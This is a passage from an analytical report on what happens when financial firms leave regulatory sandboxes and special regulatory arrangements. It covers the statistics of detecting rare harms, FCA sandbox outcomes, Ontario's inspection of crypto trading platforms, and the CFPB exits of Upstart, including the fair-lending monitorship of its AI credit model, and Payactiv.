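Drug regulators plan around this limit. In one guideline, the ICH, an international body that sets standards for drug testing, accepts 100 patients treated for at least a year as part of the safety data. If none has a serious reaction, the true yearly rate is probably no higher than 3%. The ICH expects about 1,500 people to take the drug in total, so if none has a serious short-term reaction, the true rate is probably no higher than 1 in 500. Australia's first sandbox exemption allowed financial technology firms to serve up to 100 retail clients for up to 12 months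 (ASIC 2016). Even if none of those clients had been harmed, the true rate of harm could still have been 3%.

The bound assumes that someone would have noticed the harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers who see a count of zero to ask how thorough the checks were, how many patients were studied, and for how long. If the checks catch only half of all harm, the bound doubles to 6/n, and 300 cases with no recorded harm are compatible with a harm rate of 1 in 50. The bound also does not cover harm that takes years to appear.

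Showing that the rate has changed takes far more cases. The usual approximation for the number needed in each period is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is the rate during the trial and p₂ the rate afterwards. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so that researchers would wrongly report a change one time in 20 if there were none. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is their chance of detecting a change of this size if it is real. For a rise from 1 to 2 per 1,000, the result is 7.84 × 0.002995 / 0.000001, or roughly 23,500 cases in each period.

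Detecting a doubling takes this many cases because so few customers are harmed, only about 24 in 23,500 cases during the trial and 47 in the same number afterwards. Chance makes the gap between two such counts vary by about eight either way, so the expected gap of 23 or 24 is just large enough to detect reliably.

Few trials come close to the number of cases needed. The Arizona Legislature's *41-5605. Scope* limits a sandbox test to 10,000 consumers, or 17,500 if the firm shows that it has enough capital, risk management and oversight. With one case per consumer and 10,000 consumers in each period, researchers would have less than an even chance of detecting the doubling. A firm's growth after exit helps only up to a point, because even if researchers knew the later rate exactly, they would still need more than 10,000 cases from the trial itself. A six-month test with 500 customers would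 probably contain no harm of this kind.

Researchers could pool firms, since 47 tests with 500 customers each would give 23,500 cases. But every firm would have to count the same harm in the same way, and outcomes for customers of the same firm are not independent, because a single software fault can hurt hundreds of them. If each firm contributes 100 customers and the correlation between their outcomes is 0.02, the study needs about three times as many cases as it would if the outcomes were independent.

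Some harm also happens whatever the firm does, so a count of harms is hard to interpret without a comparison group. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of an inhaled painkiller already on the market, planned for 1,250 patients. If none of them had liver problems, the upper bound on the rate would have been 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 cases in a group that size even without the drug, so they added a comparison group of similar size, treated at the same time without it, and another comparison group to increase statistical power.

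Small trials are better suited to detecting changes in common problems. Detecting a rise in unsuitable advice from 5% to 10% takes about 430 cases in each period. A change in a firm's controls can take even fewer cases to detect. If advisers checked 95% of recommendations during the trial and 80% afterwards, fewer than 100 cases in each period would be enough. A regulator with data on a few hundred customers can therefore learn whether a firm kept up its checks, even when it cannot tell whether dropping them caused serious harm.

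### Ranking the evidence

Evidence about real firms rarely comes from a study like the one described above. Medicine grades weaker evidence with a formal system called GRADE, in which studies without random assignment start at "low" certainty. Mohan and colleagues had 6,825 patients, but the certainty for all their main outcomes was still "very low", so a large sample does not make up for a weak design. For firms leaving trials, a simpler ranking from strongest to weakest is enough. It applies to claims about firms in general. For a single firm, an inspector's finding that it switched off a control can be stronger evidence than a poor comparison of complaint counts.

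1. A controlled comparison sets firms that left a trial against similar firms over the same months. It can support a claim that leaving caused the change, if the two groups would otherwise have moved together.
2. An administrative record is information that a public body or complaints scheme collects routinely, such as inspection results or crash reports. It can establish how often something was recorded, but a trend means little unless detection and reporting rules stayed the same.
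3. A documented case is a detailed account of one firm by a court, regulator or independent investigator. It can prove that a firm dropped a control and sometimes why. It cannot show how common this is, because investigators usually pick firms where something has already gone wrong.
4. A firm's own statement is good evidence of what the firm promised and weak evidence of what it did. It deserves more weight when the firm admits something embarrassing, or when lying would be an offence, as it is in a notification to the Australian regulator.

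## What do fintech sandbox records show about firms after exit?

Financial technology (fintech) sandbox records show fairly well whether firms launched, raised money and stayed in business, but contain much less about how those firms treated customers after the trial. The nearest evidence on conduct comes from newly licensed British firms, whether or not they had been in the sandbox, and from Canadian trading platforms whose exit from their sandbox was mostly nominal.

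### How many firms went through

By March 2026 the FCA had accepted just over 200 firms into its sandbox, from more than 800 applications. Those totals are sums of the yearly figures in the FCA's *Information on number of sandbox applications received from 2021-2025* (2026), a reply to a freedom of information request. Until 2021 the FCA admitted firms in groups called cohorts, but since then firms have been able to apply at any time.

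| Period | Applications | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cohort (2016) | 69 | 24 | 35% |
| Second cohort (2017) | 77 | 31 | 40% |
| Third to seventh cohorts (2017–2021) | 355 | 111 | 31% |
| After the cohorts, to December 2022 | 77 | 2 | 3% |
| January to December 2023 | 51 | 4 | 8% |
| April 2023 to March 2024 (overlaps the row above) | 43 | 4 | 9% |
| April 2024 to March 2025 | 52 | 16 | 31% |
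| April 2025 to March 2026 | 142 | 14 | 10% |

Firms entering the sandbox now may differ from those that entered in 2016. According to the FCA's *Theme 4*, a page of performance figures, the regulator gives priority to firms that are ready for live testing and can move quickly towards authorisation, including by applying for it within three months. If more of the recent entrants graduate, it may be because of how they were selected.

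The most quoted figures about exit come from very few firms. The FCA reported in 2017 that 75% of the 24 firms in the first cohort, or 18, had completed testing. Of those 18, 90% (about 16 firms) were heading for a wider launch, and a third (about six) had changed their business model. The 90% figure describes firms' plans, and the FCA published these figures before anyone could know how the launched products would turn out.

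Many later entrants never tested their products. The FCA accepted 35 retail lending firms up to the end of 2023, but only 36% of them, or about 13, ran a test, according to the FCA's ten-year review. The share was 44% for wholesale firms and 67% for firms that aimed to widen access to financial services. In the first two cohorts, some firms could not open a bank account or secure a partner they needed. Counting every accepted firm as a graduate would therefore include many that never ran a trial.

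Firms can also return to the sandbox after leaving. Amplifi, which uses AI to make financial and legal disclosures clearer to customers, took part in 2022–23, and the FCA accepted it again in 2026. A firm that hopes to return has a reason to stay on good terms with the regulator, so it may behave better between trials than one that has left for good.

### Funding and survival

By April 2021, about 24 of the 108 firms in the first six cohorts of the UK regulator's sandbox (22%) had gone out of business, according to a count by the news site AltFi. *More than one-fifth of fintechs in the UK regulator's sandbox have collapsed* (Chatenay, 2021) compares this with a 60% failure rate for new British businesses within three years. The comparison understates failure among sandbox firms, because the sixth cohort had entered only nine months earlier. In the second cohort, which had entered about four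 years earlier, nine of the 24 firms (38%) had closed.

A start-up can treat every customer well and still close because too few people wanted its product. But if the firms with the weakest controls were also the most likely to close, a later survey of the survivors would make sandbox graduates look more careful than they were as a group.

In *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020) studied fundraising by British fintech firms from 2014 to mid-2019, when five cohorts entered the sandbox. They first compared the change in each cohort's fundraising after entry with the change over the same period at firms that the FCA accepted into later cohorts. Firms that had entered raised about 15% more over the next two years, a difference of roughly $700,000.

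The FCA eventually accepted every firm in this comparison, so its preference for promising firms cannot easily explain the difference. Fundraising in the two groups had also followed similar trends before entry. The researchers then compared sandbox firms with firms that never entered, matched on age, industry, location and the chief executive's gender, and the estimate was 15.1%. The published version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), also reports that entry improved survival rates and increased patenting.

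For the question of conduct, the timing of the money matters more than the amount. The effect of entry on funding was strongest in the first two quarters, when a firm on a six-month test would usually still be testing. A year after entry, it was small and no longer statistically significant. Cornelli and colleagues infer that investors treated admission as a certificate of quality, because money would have arrived more gradually if investors had been learning from each firm's performance. This suggests that investors were mostly reacting to the FCA's decision to admit the firm, before it had any post-trial conduct for them to judge.

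Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, tried to separate two reasons why sandbox firms might do well. The FCA may choose stronger firms, or taking part may make firms stronger. They paired each sandbox firm with a fast-growing start-up founded in the same year and industry, and estimated an equation of this form:

outcome = a + b × (firm ever admitted) + c × (firm already admitted by this date) + other factors

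The term b measures how sandbox firms differ from other firms at any date, and c measures what changes once they enter. Sandbox firms did better than their matches, but the researchers found no significant improvement after entry, so the difference appeared to come from b rather than c.

This seems to contradict the 15% rise in funding, but the two results may be compatible. The fundraising comparison had only 38 pairs of firms, so it could have missed a modest effect. It also covered up to three years after entry, so a gain concentrated in the first six months would look smaller when averaged over the whole period.

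Hellmann and colleagues found strong effects on other companies. After a start-up entered the sandbox, more start-ups appeared in its industry and they raised more money. One explanation they offer is that new firms can copy what the regulator has already accepted. In their example, an early crowdfunding platform agreed with the FCA that investors could certify themselves through short online tutorials and quizzes, and later platforms could expect to use the same method. If other companies copy sandbox firms in this way, a safeguard that worked for one closely watched company may spread to others that never had a case officer.

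None of these outcomes measures conduct. Suppose two advice firms leave the sandbox, raise £2 million each and are still in business three years later. One keeps paying qualified advisers £100,000 a year to check its recommendations, and the other stops. A study of funding and survival would count both as successes. Dropping the checks could even improve the second firm's chance of surviving, because its money will last longer. Survival does suggest that no regulator has shut the firm down, but a firm can have serious failings and keep its licence, as Monzo's fine showed.

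Both research teams also measured changes from the date firms entered the sandbox. Even if they had studied complaints instead of funding, their results would have combined the effect of being in the trial with the effect of leaving it.

### What the FCA found at newly licensed firms

Firms that graduate from the sandbox join a larger population of newly authorised firms, some of which the FCA has examined closely. Its Early and High Growth Oversight function began with a pilot of 32 newly authorised firms in 2021–22. The pilot covered new licensees in general, not specifically sandbox graduates, so its findings show what can go wrong soon after licensing but cannot show what effect the sandbox had.

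The most common problems were with advertising, according to the FCA's *Raising standards in new firms and financial promotions*. Some firms described their products as "FCA approved", although the FCA authorises firms and does not approve their products. Some advertised services they had no permission to provide, which would leave customers with much less protection. Others advertised attractive returns they could not substantiate. The FCA made each firm correct the problem, but it does not report how many firms had each one, so each problem could have affected anywhere from a few of the 32 firms to most of them.

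All 32 firms had recently satisfied the FCA that they met its standards and would continue to meet them. The FCA was too optimistic about at least some of them, even on something as visible as a website. Leaving "FCA approved" off a page costs nothing, so the lapses look more like the result of misunderstanding the rules or wanting customers quickly than of a calculated decision to cut expensive controls.

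Sandbox graduates might do better on this point because a case officer has explained the rules to them, or worse because they have more to boast about. Some firms in the pilot wrongly claimed to have worked with the regulator on a product, and the FCA objected: "We don't work with firms to develop what they offer." Yet in 2017 the FCA wrote that the sandbox gave it "oversight of, and input into, firms' business models". A founder who had spent six months discussing safeguards with a case officer might understandably struggle to distinguish that input from working together on a product.

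In its later review of 15 fast-growing firms, the FCA found not only the governance problems described earlier but also missing or incomplete board minutes, management reports that referred to superseded documents, and too little attention in some firms to whether customers were getting fair value. Some firms' wind-down plans were out of date or impractical.

The wind-down plans are the closest link to the sandbox, where every firm must have a plan for closing the test without harming its customers. A plan for returning money to 500 customers is little use to a firm with 50,000, even if nobody has deliberately abandoned it. The review also covered good practice, such as firms adding independent directors, training staff to cover for one another, or improving their controls after a cyber incident. It has no earlier observations of the same 15 firms, so it cannot show whether controls usually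 get better or worse as firms grow.

### Canada's platforms left the sandbox but kept their waivers

Canadian securities regulators kept cryptoasset trading platforms (websites and apps where people buy and hold Bitcoin and similar assets) on firm-by-firm waivers after the platforms left the sandbox. Sarro, in *Sandbox Fictions*, calls this exit nominal. When Sarro wrote, 19 platforms were operating under such waivers, and the terms sometimes differed between platforms without public explanation.

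An important safeguard for customers' assets seems to have held after the sandbox formally ended. The greatest danger for a platform's customers is that its managers will steal their assets or fail to look after them, as the collapses of Canada's QuadrigaCX in 2019 and of FTX in 2022 illustrated. Sarro concludes that the Canadian regulators' efforts reduced this risk. But the regulators had kept special terms in force, so the result supports writing safeguards into a firm's lasting permission and doesn't show what the platforms would have done without them.

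Regulators enforced other terms less strictly. During 2023 and 2024, they tolerated trading in stablecoins, cryptoassets designed to hold a steady value against something like the US dollar, even though their own public statements suggested that the waivers did not allow it. In the deterrence model, the chance of detection was high because the trading was public, but the expected penalty was close to zero. The regulators may have had good reasons, such as believing the terms were out of date, but a platform could reasonably conclude that the written terms were not the ones they would enforce.

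The most direct evidence of conduct comes from an inspection of six platforms in Ontario, in which Ontario Securities Commission staff checked whether the platforms were keeping to the conditions of their waivers. *OSC Staff Notice 33-757* describes the inspection. The commission published the notice in December 2024, according to the law firm BLG's summary, *Best practices from the Ontario Securities Commission* (2025).

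Securities dealers in Canada normally have to judge whether each trade suits the client. Four of the six platforms had a waiver from this duty, and in return they had to meet three conditions that the notice discusses in detail:

- They had to cap most clients' net purchases of many cryptoassets at $30,000 a year. The cap did not cover Bitcoin, Ether and a few others, or clients in four provinces.
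- They had to assess whether an account was appropriate for each client, taking into account the client's experience, finances and tolerance for risk, and repeat the assessment at least once a year.
- They had to set a limit on each client's losses that reflected the client's circumstances, and step in as the client approached it.

Staff found no breaches of the purchase cap at any platform it applied to. The assessments were weaker. One platform took a "tick box" approach and did not follow up inconsistent answers, and some relied on outdated information about their clients. As a result, platforms sometimes opened or kept accounts that were not appropriate for the client.

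The loss limits were weaker still. Staff found many cases in which a platform had not tailored the limit to the client. Some firms considered only the client's risk tolerance. Others used a market trigger, such as a 20% fall in the price of Bitcoin over 60 days, which would apply equally to someone who had invested spare cash and someone who had invested all their savings. Some clients kept trading past their limit while the platform did nothing meaningful to discourage them.

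The pattern fits the prediction that firms will keep controls that are cheap and easy to check and neglect those that need judgement. Software can enforce a $30,000 cap automatically, and an inspector can verify it from the transaction records. Working out what a client can afford to lose takes more effort and may cost the platform trading fees.

But the inspection cannot show that conduct got worse, because the Ontario Securities Commission did not report how the six platforms had behaved in any earlier trial, or which of them had been through one. They may have been setting poor loss limits from the start. It is also unclear from the notice how many platforms had each failing, so it is better evidence of which controls were weak than of how many firms neglected them.

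### What a count of penalties could add

Penalties against former sandbox firms would be more direct evidence of misconduct than funding or closures, but a simple tally would be hard to interpret. One reason is that it must be compared with the total number of sandbox firms, and published totals for Britain differ. For the first five cohorts, the FCA gives 131 acceptances, Cornelli and colleagues give 118 firms, and Hellmann and colleagues give 111. Part of the gap may arise because the FCA's public list names a firm only once it has begun testing.

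Suppose 110 firms tested, and each had a 1% chance of receiving a public penalty in the following years. The chance that none received one would be 0.99¹¹⁰, or about one in three. A clean record would therefore be weak evidence that graduates behave unusually well. If three had received penalties, the rate would be 2.7%, which would mean little without the rate for other start-ups of the same age and type.

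Penalties also depend on how closely regulators inspect a firm, so a sandbox graduate under enhanced supervision might receive more of them than a worse firm that nobody has inspected. Firms that pass an inspection are even harder to count, because regulators often have no reason to announce that they found nothing wrong. Ontario's finding on the purchase cap is a partial exception, though it covers a single rule and the commission did not name the firms in its notice. Histories of individual companies, such as Upstart and Payactiv in the United States, can show more of what changed, but only for those companies.

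### The argument over the first ten years

In a 2025 review of the first decade of fintech sandboxes, Allen concluded that they appear to help the firms that take part, but that the evidence does not show whether anyone else benefits. Most of the research measures funding, survival or patents. Allen points out that the FCA judged its sandbox's first year against four aims, three of which mainly serve the firms: getting ideas to market faster, finding finance, and bringing more products to market. The fourth, building in consumer safeguards, is mainly about the public.

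Allen also doubts how much regulators can learn from the firms that apply. A company that designed its product to comply with existing law doesn't need a sandbox, and a company that insists the law doesn't cover it won't seek one. The trials therefore leave out some of the most and least cautious firms.

Allen also objects to the cost of sandboxes. In a 2019 report that Allen cites, almost two thirds of the regulators interviewed said they had significantly underestimated the resources a sandbox would require. A regulator that has overspent on trials may have little left to follow firms after they exit.

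Defenders of the programmes read the record very differently. The Global City's *When regulation enables innovation* (2026), which presents the views of the City of London Corporation, calls sandboxes "strategic infrastructure" that attracts capital and talent. In it, Colin Payne, the FCA's head of innovation, says that testing with real customers has shortened the time to market and helped firms identify safeguards to build into their products. The article reports that sandbox firms were 50% more likely to raise funding than comparable firms and raised 15% more on average.

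Those figures match the findings of Cornelli and colleagues, whom Allen also cites. The two sides mostly disagree about what should count as success. The defenders have a good case if the aim is to help young firms raise money, but they should be more cautious because Hellmann and colleagues found no clear improvement. The funding figures are irrelevant if the aim is to protect consumers, and Cornelli and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that too little time had passed to evaluate effects on consumers or financial stability.

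The defenders' case studies do not fill the gap. The Global City's main example is Shawbrook, a bank that tested AI models for fighting financial crime in the FCA's Supercharged Sandbox, a secure computing environment with data and software. The bank praised the sandbox partly because some of the questions it explored there are hard to work through in a live business. The sandbox may be very useful, but the test involved no customers, so it produced no conduct to compare with the bank's later conduct.

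In its ten-year review, the FCA follows up many of its case studies under the heading "Where are they now?". Globacap, which helps companies raise capital, had launched its platform and won recognition as one of Britain's fastest-growing technology firms. OneID, a digital identity company, had gained customers and several rounds of investment. The entry for Karma Technologies, which offered interest-free salary advances, contains only the firm's praise for the sandbox. The entry for Laka, a bicycle insurer that charges customers each month for the claims it has settled, up to a cap, is more informative. It confirms that Laka now has full authorisation without restrictions and operates on a larger scale, but it doesn't cover the complaints or refused claims that a customer would want to know about.

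Allen is right that evidence on consumers is missing, but that does not show that consumers were harmed. Allen also cites Sarro's work to support the concern that sandboxes put innovators ahead of consumers. The tolerance of stablecoin trading is consistent with that concern. However, platforms got better at looking after customers' assets, which counts against it, and theft or loss of those assets was the larger risk.

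Payne's claim about safeguards is the part of the defence most relevant to conduct after exit, and the FCA could check it without a large study. The FCA helped design the extra safeguards for individual tests, so it should know what each firm had in place at the end. A year or two later, it could ask the surviving firms which of those safeguards they still use, then inspect a sample of their records to verify their answers.

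## What changed when Upstart and Payactiv gave up their regulatory protection?

In June 2022 two American financial companies, Upstart and Payactiv, each asked to end a special arrangement with their regulator early. Both wanted to change their products without waiting for regulatory review. The record shows fairly clearly which obligations to the regulator ended for each firm, but contains very little about how customers fared afterwards.

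The regulator was the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US federal agency that enforces consumer finance law. Neither arrangement was a small test. Upstart's platform produced 1.3 million loans in 2021, and Payactiv had been in business for seven years when it applied and asked for no limit on customers. Growth is therefore less likely to explain a change in either firm's behavior than it would be for a start-up that leaves a sandbox with 500 customers.

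### Upstart's two letters

Banks use Upstart's online platform to make personal loans. An AI model predicts how likely each applicant is to default or repay early, using education and employment history alongside ordinary credit data. Software converts the prediction into an interest rate. If that rate exceeds every eligible lender's maximum, the platform turns the applicant down.

A lender that uses unusual data risks breaking the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids discrimination based on race, sex, age and several other characteristics. In September 2017 the CFPB issued its first no-action letter, to Upstart. Staff wrote that they did not currently intend to recommend action against the company under the Act over the model it had described. In return, Upstart agreed to report regularly on its applications, lending decisions and handling of risks to consumers.

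A new letter replaced this one on 30 November 2020 and was meant to last 36 months. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues new no-action letter to Upstart* (2020), it also covered the CFPB's powers over unfair, deceptive or abusive practices, and Upstart accepted more duties in exchange. The company had to:

- notify the CFPB of significant changes to the model before making them
- supply technical documents and reports on how its customers and the model's performance were changing
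- test the model periodically for unequal effects on different groups, and send in the results
- look for versions of the model that would discriminate less
- give the CFPB access to the software code it used to carry out this plan.

The duty to give notice of changes was likely to cause trouble from the start. In its 2020 application, Upstart reported nine major versions of the model since 2014, or about one every eight months, plus numerous minor ones. At that rate, it would release four or five major versions during the letter's 36-month term.

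In 2019, the CFPB published some results from the first letter in *An update on credit access and the Bureau's first No-Action Letter*. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than a hypothetical traditional model, with interest rates 16% lower on average. Approvals were 23% to 29% higher in every racial, ethnic and sex group tested, and no disparities required further analysis under the compliance plan.

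Upstart ran these simulations itself, and the CFPB did not replicate them. The agency said so, but American Banker's *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities* later described them as the agency's own tests. A firm's figures can evidently gain authority just by appearing on a regulator's website.

### Eight weeks from notice to exit

On 13 April 2022, Upstart notified the CFPB that it planned to add many new variables to its model. The CFPB asked for more time to review them. To respond promptly to changes in the market, Upstart then applied to shorten the letter's term from 36 months to 18, which would have made it expire on 30 May. The CFPB treated this as a request to end the letter and did so on 8 June.

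At the 2021 rate, Upstart's partners would have made about 200,000 loans in those eight weeks, so waiting would have been expensive if the old model had started to misjudge risk. But a discriminatory new variable would also have affected many people before anyone noticed, which is a good reason to review new variables first.

Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues order terminating Upstart no-action letter* (2022) quotes the termination order as saying that the agency had "not performed the analysis necessary" to decide whether Upstart's model violated the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Upstart had been reporting to the CFPB for nearly five years. The CFPB worried that the public would read the letter as an endorsement, and wrote that it could responsibly keep the letter in place only with more rigorous monitoring, which would take more time and resources. It agreed with Upstart that such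 a review would prevent quick business decisions.

Upstart gave up nearly 18 months of protection when it left. The CFPB could again take action against it over the model, and the letter no longer required the company to give notice of changes, submit reports or open its code. In a statement that day, Upstart promised to keep testing every loan application for fairness and every model update before release. It also promised a transparent relationship with the CFPB but did not commit to sending it the test results.

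### A private monitor on both sides of the exit

Upstart had another outsider examining its model. In February 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, published a study in which a sample graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, faced higher borrowing costs than a graduate of New York University. Upstart disputed the findings but stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores. On 1 December 2020, it signed an agreement with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to have the law firm Relman Colfax and its statistical consultants test the model and publish their findings.

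The monitorship ran until March 2024, so it covered about 18 months before Upstart left the CFPB's programme and almost 22 months after. Such coverage is rare, and it could have produced the before-and-after comparison that sandbox records lack.

Relman tested mainly for disparate impact, which is discrimination that can occur without any intent. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021), the second of four reports with that title, sets out the legal test in three steps:

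1. Does a neutral policy, such as a lending model, put a protected group at a material disadvantage?
2. If so, does the policy serve a legitimate business need?
3. If it does, could a reasonable alternative meet the same need with less harm to the group?

A lender that fails the second step, or that rejects an alternative which satisfies the third, is breaking the law on this account.

For the first step, Relman divided each protected group's approval rate by that of a comparison group. If a lender approves 34% of Black applicants and 40% of white applicants, the ratio is 0.85. Relman treated a ratio below 0.90 as a disparity large enough to investigate, which is a stricter threshold than the 0.80 rule of thumb used in American employment law.

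The ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90 in data from the first and third quarters of 2021 and the first quarter of 2022. Relman calculated the 2021 results, and Upstart supplied the 2022 result. The exact ratios are confidential. No other group that Relman tested fell below the threshold, and differences in interest rates were too small to trigger further review. Relman stressed that the approval gap did not prove a violation and that such gaps are common in credit models.

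This can be consistent with the clean result of 2019 because the two tests had different benchmarks. The tests under the 2017 letter compared Upstart's model with a traditional one, while Relman compared Black applicants with white applicants. Suppose a traditional model approves 30% of white applicants and 24% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.80, and Upstart's model approves 40% and 34%. Upstart's model approves more people in both groups and raises the ratio to 0.85, but it would still fail Relman's test.

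Relman published the 2022 finding that September, three months after Upstart left the CFPB's programme, but all the data came from the period when the no-action letter was in force. The finding is therefore not evidence that Upstart's conduct got worse after it left. Matthew Bruckner, a law professor at Howard University, told American Banker that the finding pointed to a possible weakness of no-action letters themselves.

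### The argument over a less discriminatory model

Relman then looked for a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another version of the model that would meet Upstart's business needs while disadvantaging Black applicants less. Its consultants removed different combinations of variables, adjusted the settings that control how the model learns, and retrained it many times. Relman Colfax's third report (2022) focuses on two of the resulting models, labeled Model 2 and Model 4.

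| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Higher | Higher still, at 0.90 or above |
| Prediction error | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| Applicants accepting a loan | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |

The profit figures assume that Upstart's existing model was right about every borrower, but Relman didn't think it was. The model seemed to predict too many defaults, so some of the extra borrowers might have been more profitable than predicted.

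The dispute was about how much accuracy Upstart should have to give up. Relman based its answer on the fact that any model's measured accuracy depends partly on which borrowers it is tested on. Upstart's data scientists divided past borrowers into groups, trained the model on all but one group, tested it on the remaining group, and repeated this until they had tested it on every group. From the variation between five such groups, Relman calculated that the average error had a standard error of 10 points. If Upstart repeated the exercise with new data, there was a 68% chance that the average would be within 10 points of the original.

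Relman reasoned that Upstart had accepted this uncertainty when it adopted the model, so an alternative whose average error was within the same 10 points should count as meeting the company's needs. Model 2 met this standard, but Model 4 did not.

Upstart objected that two models should be compared on the same borrowers. Suppose the existing model's errors on five groups are 480, 490, 500, 510 and 520 points, and the alternative's error is five points higher on each. The alternative's average of 505 is well inside the existing model's range, but the alternative is less accurate on all five groups. Upstart argued that its business depends on predicting as accurately as possible, because the lenders and investors who supply the money are very sensitive to errors.

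According to Relman's own report, Upstart typically updated its model only when the average improvement was at least one point, so it evidently considered fairly small gains worth an update. A loss of 4.8 points is much larger, which helps Upstart's case.

Relman replied that a measurable difference may not matter much in practice. It trained a simplified version of Upstart's model and a less discriminatory alternative on loans from before December 2018. The alternative was 8.9 points worse on other loans from the same years, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019, and it did better on two of the five groups of later loans. Model 2 was also essentially as good as the existing model at predicting default alone, which suggests that most of its extra error concerned early repayment. Such errors matter to investors, but they don't mean that more borrowers would take on loans they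 couldn't repay.

Upstart has the better statistical argument about which model is more accurate, but Relman argues more convincingly about whether so small a gap should decide which model to use. Relman's test on later loans was imperfect, though, because the alternative's variables were chosen partly using information from the later period. Relman also accepted that a court might side with Upstart. Its main worry was that a company that insists on equal accuracy may search diligently for alternatives before every update and hardly ever adopt one, because developers tune a model to do as well as possible on one measure of accuracy, and almost any alternative will do slightly worse on it.

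Upstart replaced the model before Relman finished analysing it, so Relman recommended a procedure for future versions rather than recommending Model 2 itself. Relman does not say whether the replacement contained the variables that Upstart had announced to the CFPB in April. The CFPB and Relman both faced the problem that reviewing a model takes time. A CFPB review would have delayed the product, whereas Relman could not delay an update and ended up analysing an outdated model.

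### What is known about Upstart after it left

Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations, according to Relman Colfax's final report (2024). It improved the disparate impact tests it ran before every model update, accepted the 0.90 threshold, and searched for alternatives whenever a group fell below it. It also began screening individual variables to check whether they stood in for race, sex or age. Relman recommended a stricter policy on age in September 2022, so Upstart strengthened at least one control after leaving the CFPB's programme.

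Upstart refused the most important recommendation, which was to accept any less discriminatory model whose error was within the existing model's normal range. It also planned to use a new search technique only when a group's ratio fell below 0.80, citing the cost, although Relman wanted it used below 0.90. This is roughly what the deterrence model would predict, since Upstart adopted many testing procedures but held back where a change could reduce accuracy or cost money. However, it did so openly, while a monitor was going to publish the disagreement, so this does not show a firm quietly dropping a control once nobody was watching.

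Neither report that Relman published after the exit gives an approval ratio for the model Upstart used after June 2022. Upstart told Relman that its own approach could reduce disparities substantially, but Relman did not verify this. In September 2022 the company also said that its model approved 43% more Black borrowers than traditional credit scoring, which again does not compare Black applicants with white applicants. The public evidence shows that some risk controls improved, but not whether Black applicants' chances of approval rose or fell relative to white applicants'.

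Upstart disclosed less to the CFPB after the letter ended, but the monitor's public reports continued until March 2024. A comparison of Upstart's behaviour with and without outside scrutiny would have to start from then.

### Payactiv's order and its fees

Payactiv sells earned wage access, which lets employees draw part of their earned pay before payday. It advances the money and recovers it from the next paycheck through the employer. Critics consider this a loan. If they are right, the Truth in Lending Act may require Payactiv to disclose the cost as other lenders do.

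On 30 December 2020 the CFPB ruled that Payactiv's service was not credit under that Act. The approval order was due to last two years and gave the company a "safe harbor" from liability under the Act if it kept to the terms in good faith, according to the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Issues an Approval Order to Facilitate Employee Access*. This was stronger protection than Upstart's no-action letter, which covered only what the regulator itself would do.

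McGuireWoods' *A detailed look at the CFPB's historic approval* (2021) lists the product features the order depended on. Payactiv did not check workers' credit, charge interest or late fees, or pursue anyone whose paycheck was too small to cover the advance. It charged at most $1 for a day's access. The order did not cover the company's other programmes, some of which took repayments directly from workers' bank accounts.

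Almost at once, in January 2021, the CFPB objected to marketing that called Payactiv's service "CFPB-approved". Payactiv changed the wording to say it had an approval order. Its chief executive, Safwan Shah, later told Banking Dive that the order was one of the first of its kind and "nobody knew what was really okay". The FCA found the same kind of claim at newly licensed British firms.

Complaints continued in October 2021, when two consumer advocacy groups, the National Consumer Law Center (2021) and the Center for Responsible Lending, asked the CFPB to revoke the order. They accused Payactiv of citing the order as a "clear signal" that the company set the "gold standard", and of using it to lobby state legislatures for exemptions that would cover more expensive products. These accusations come from opponents, but they concern what Payactiv did while it still had special treatment.

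On 3 June 2022 the CFPB told Payactiv that it was considering ending the order because of public statements that wrongly suggested a CFPB endorsement. On 21 June Payactiv replied that it planned to change its fees, which would have required modifying the order, and asked the CFPB to end the order instead. The termination order of 30 June records that the company wanted to make material changes "without CFPB review", according to Bloomberg Law's *Earned Wage Access Firm Payactiv Loses CFPB Special Treatment* (2022).

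Payactiv (2022) announced the new fees on the same day. It presented its departure as a choice made to offer free options quickly. It mentioned the CFPB's feedback on its wording in early 2021 but left out the warning of 3 June. The omission is a small example of the selective disclosure that the deterrence model predicts, although the CFPB published the warning that same day.

| Service | Before exit | Announced at exit |
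|---|---|---|
| Early pay for workers whose wages go onto a Payactiv card | No access fee | No access fee |
| Early pay for other workers | $1 a day, up to $3 for a one-week pay period or $5 for two weeks | No access fee |
| Instant transfer | $1.99 each, on top of any access fee | Optional fee, amount not stated |

Payactiv already charged a fee for faster delivery. Its *Compliance Assistance Sandbox Application* mentions charges for workers who chose to receive money through Visa or Walmart, and the advocacy groups' letter of October 2021 gives the fee as $1.99. The change Payactiv announced was therefore a price cut, with no sign of a new charge.

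How much workers saved depends on the fee for instant transfers, because several companies in the industry told the National Consumer Law Center that about 90% of users choose instant payment. Under the old prices, a worker without a Payactiv card who drew pay instantly on four days in a two-week period would have paid $11.96, made up of $4 for access and $7.96 for the transfers. Under the new prices, the same worker would pay $7.96 if the transfer fee stayed at $1.99, but $11.96 again if Payactiv raised it to $2.99.

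The announcement also shows only what Payactiv planned, which was to offer the new fees from the third quarter of 2022 and move most employers onto them by the end of the year. A sample of what workers were charged in 2023 would show whether it did so.

### Did the firms leave to loosen their controls?

It is reasonable to ask whether both firms left because they wanted to do something the CFPB would have stopped. Upstart left when the regulator wanted to look more closely at its new variables, and Payactiv asked to leave 18 days after a warning.

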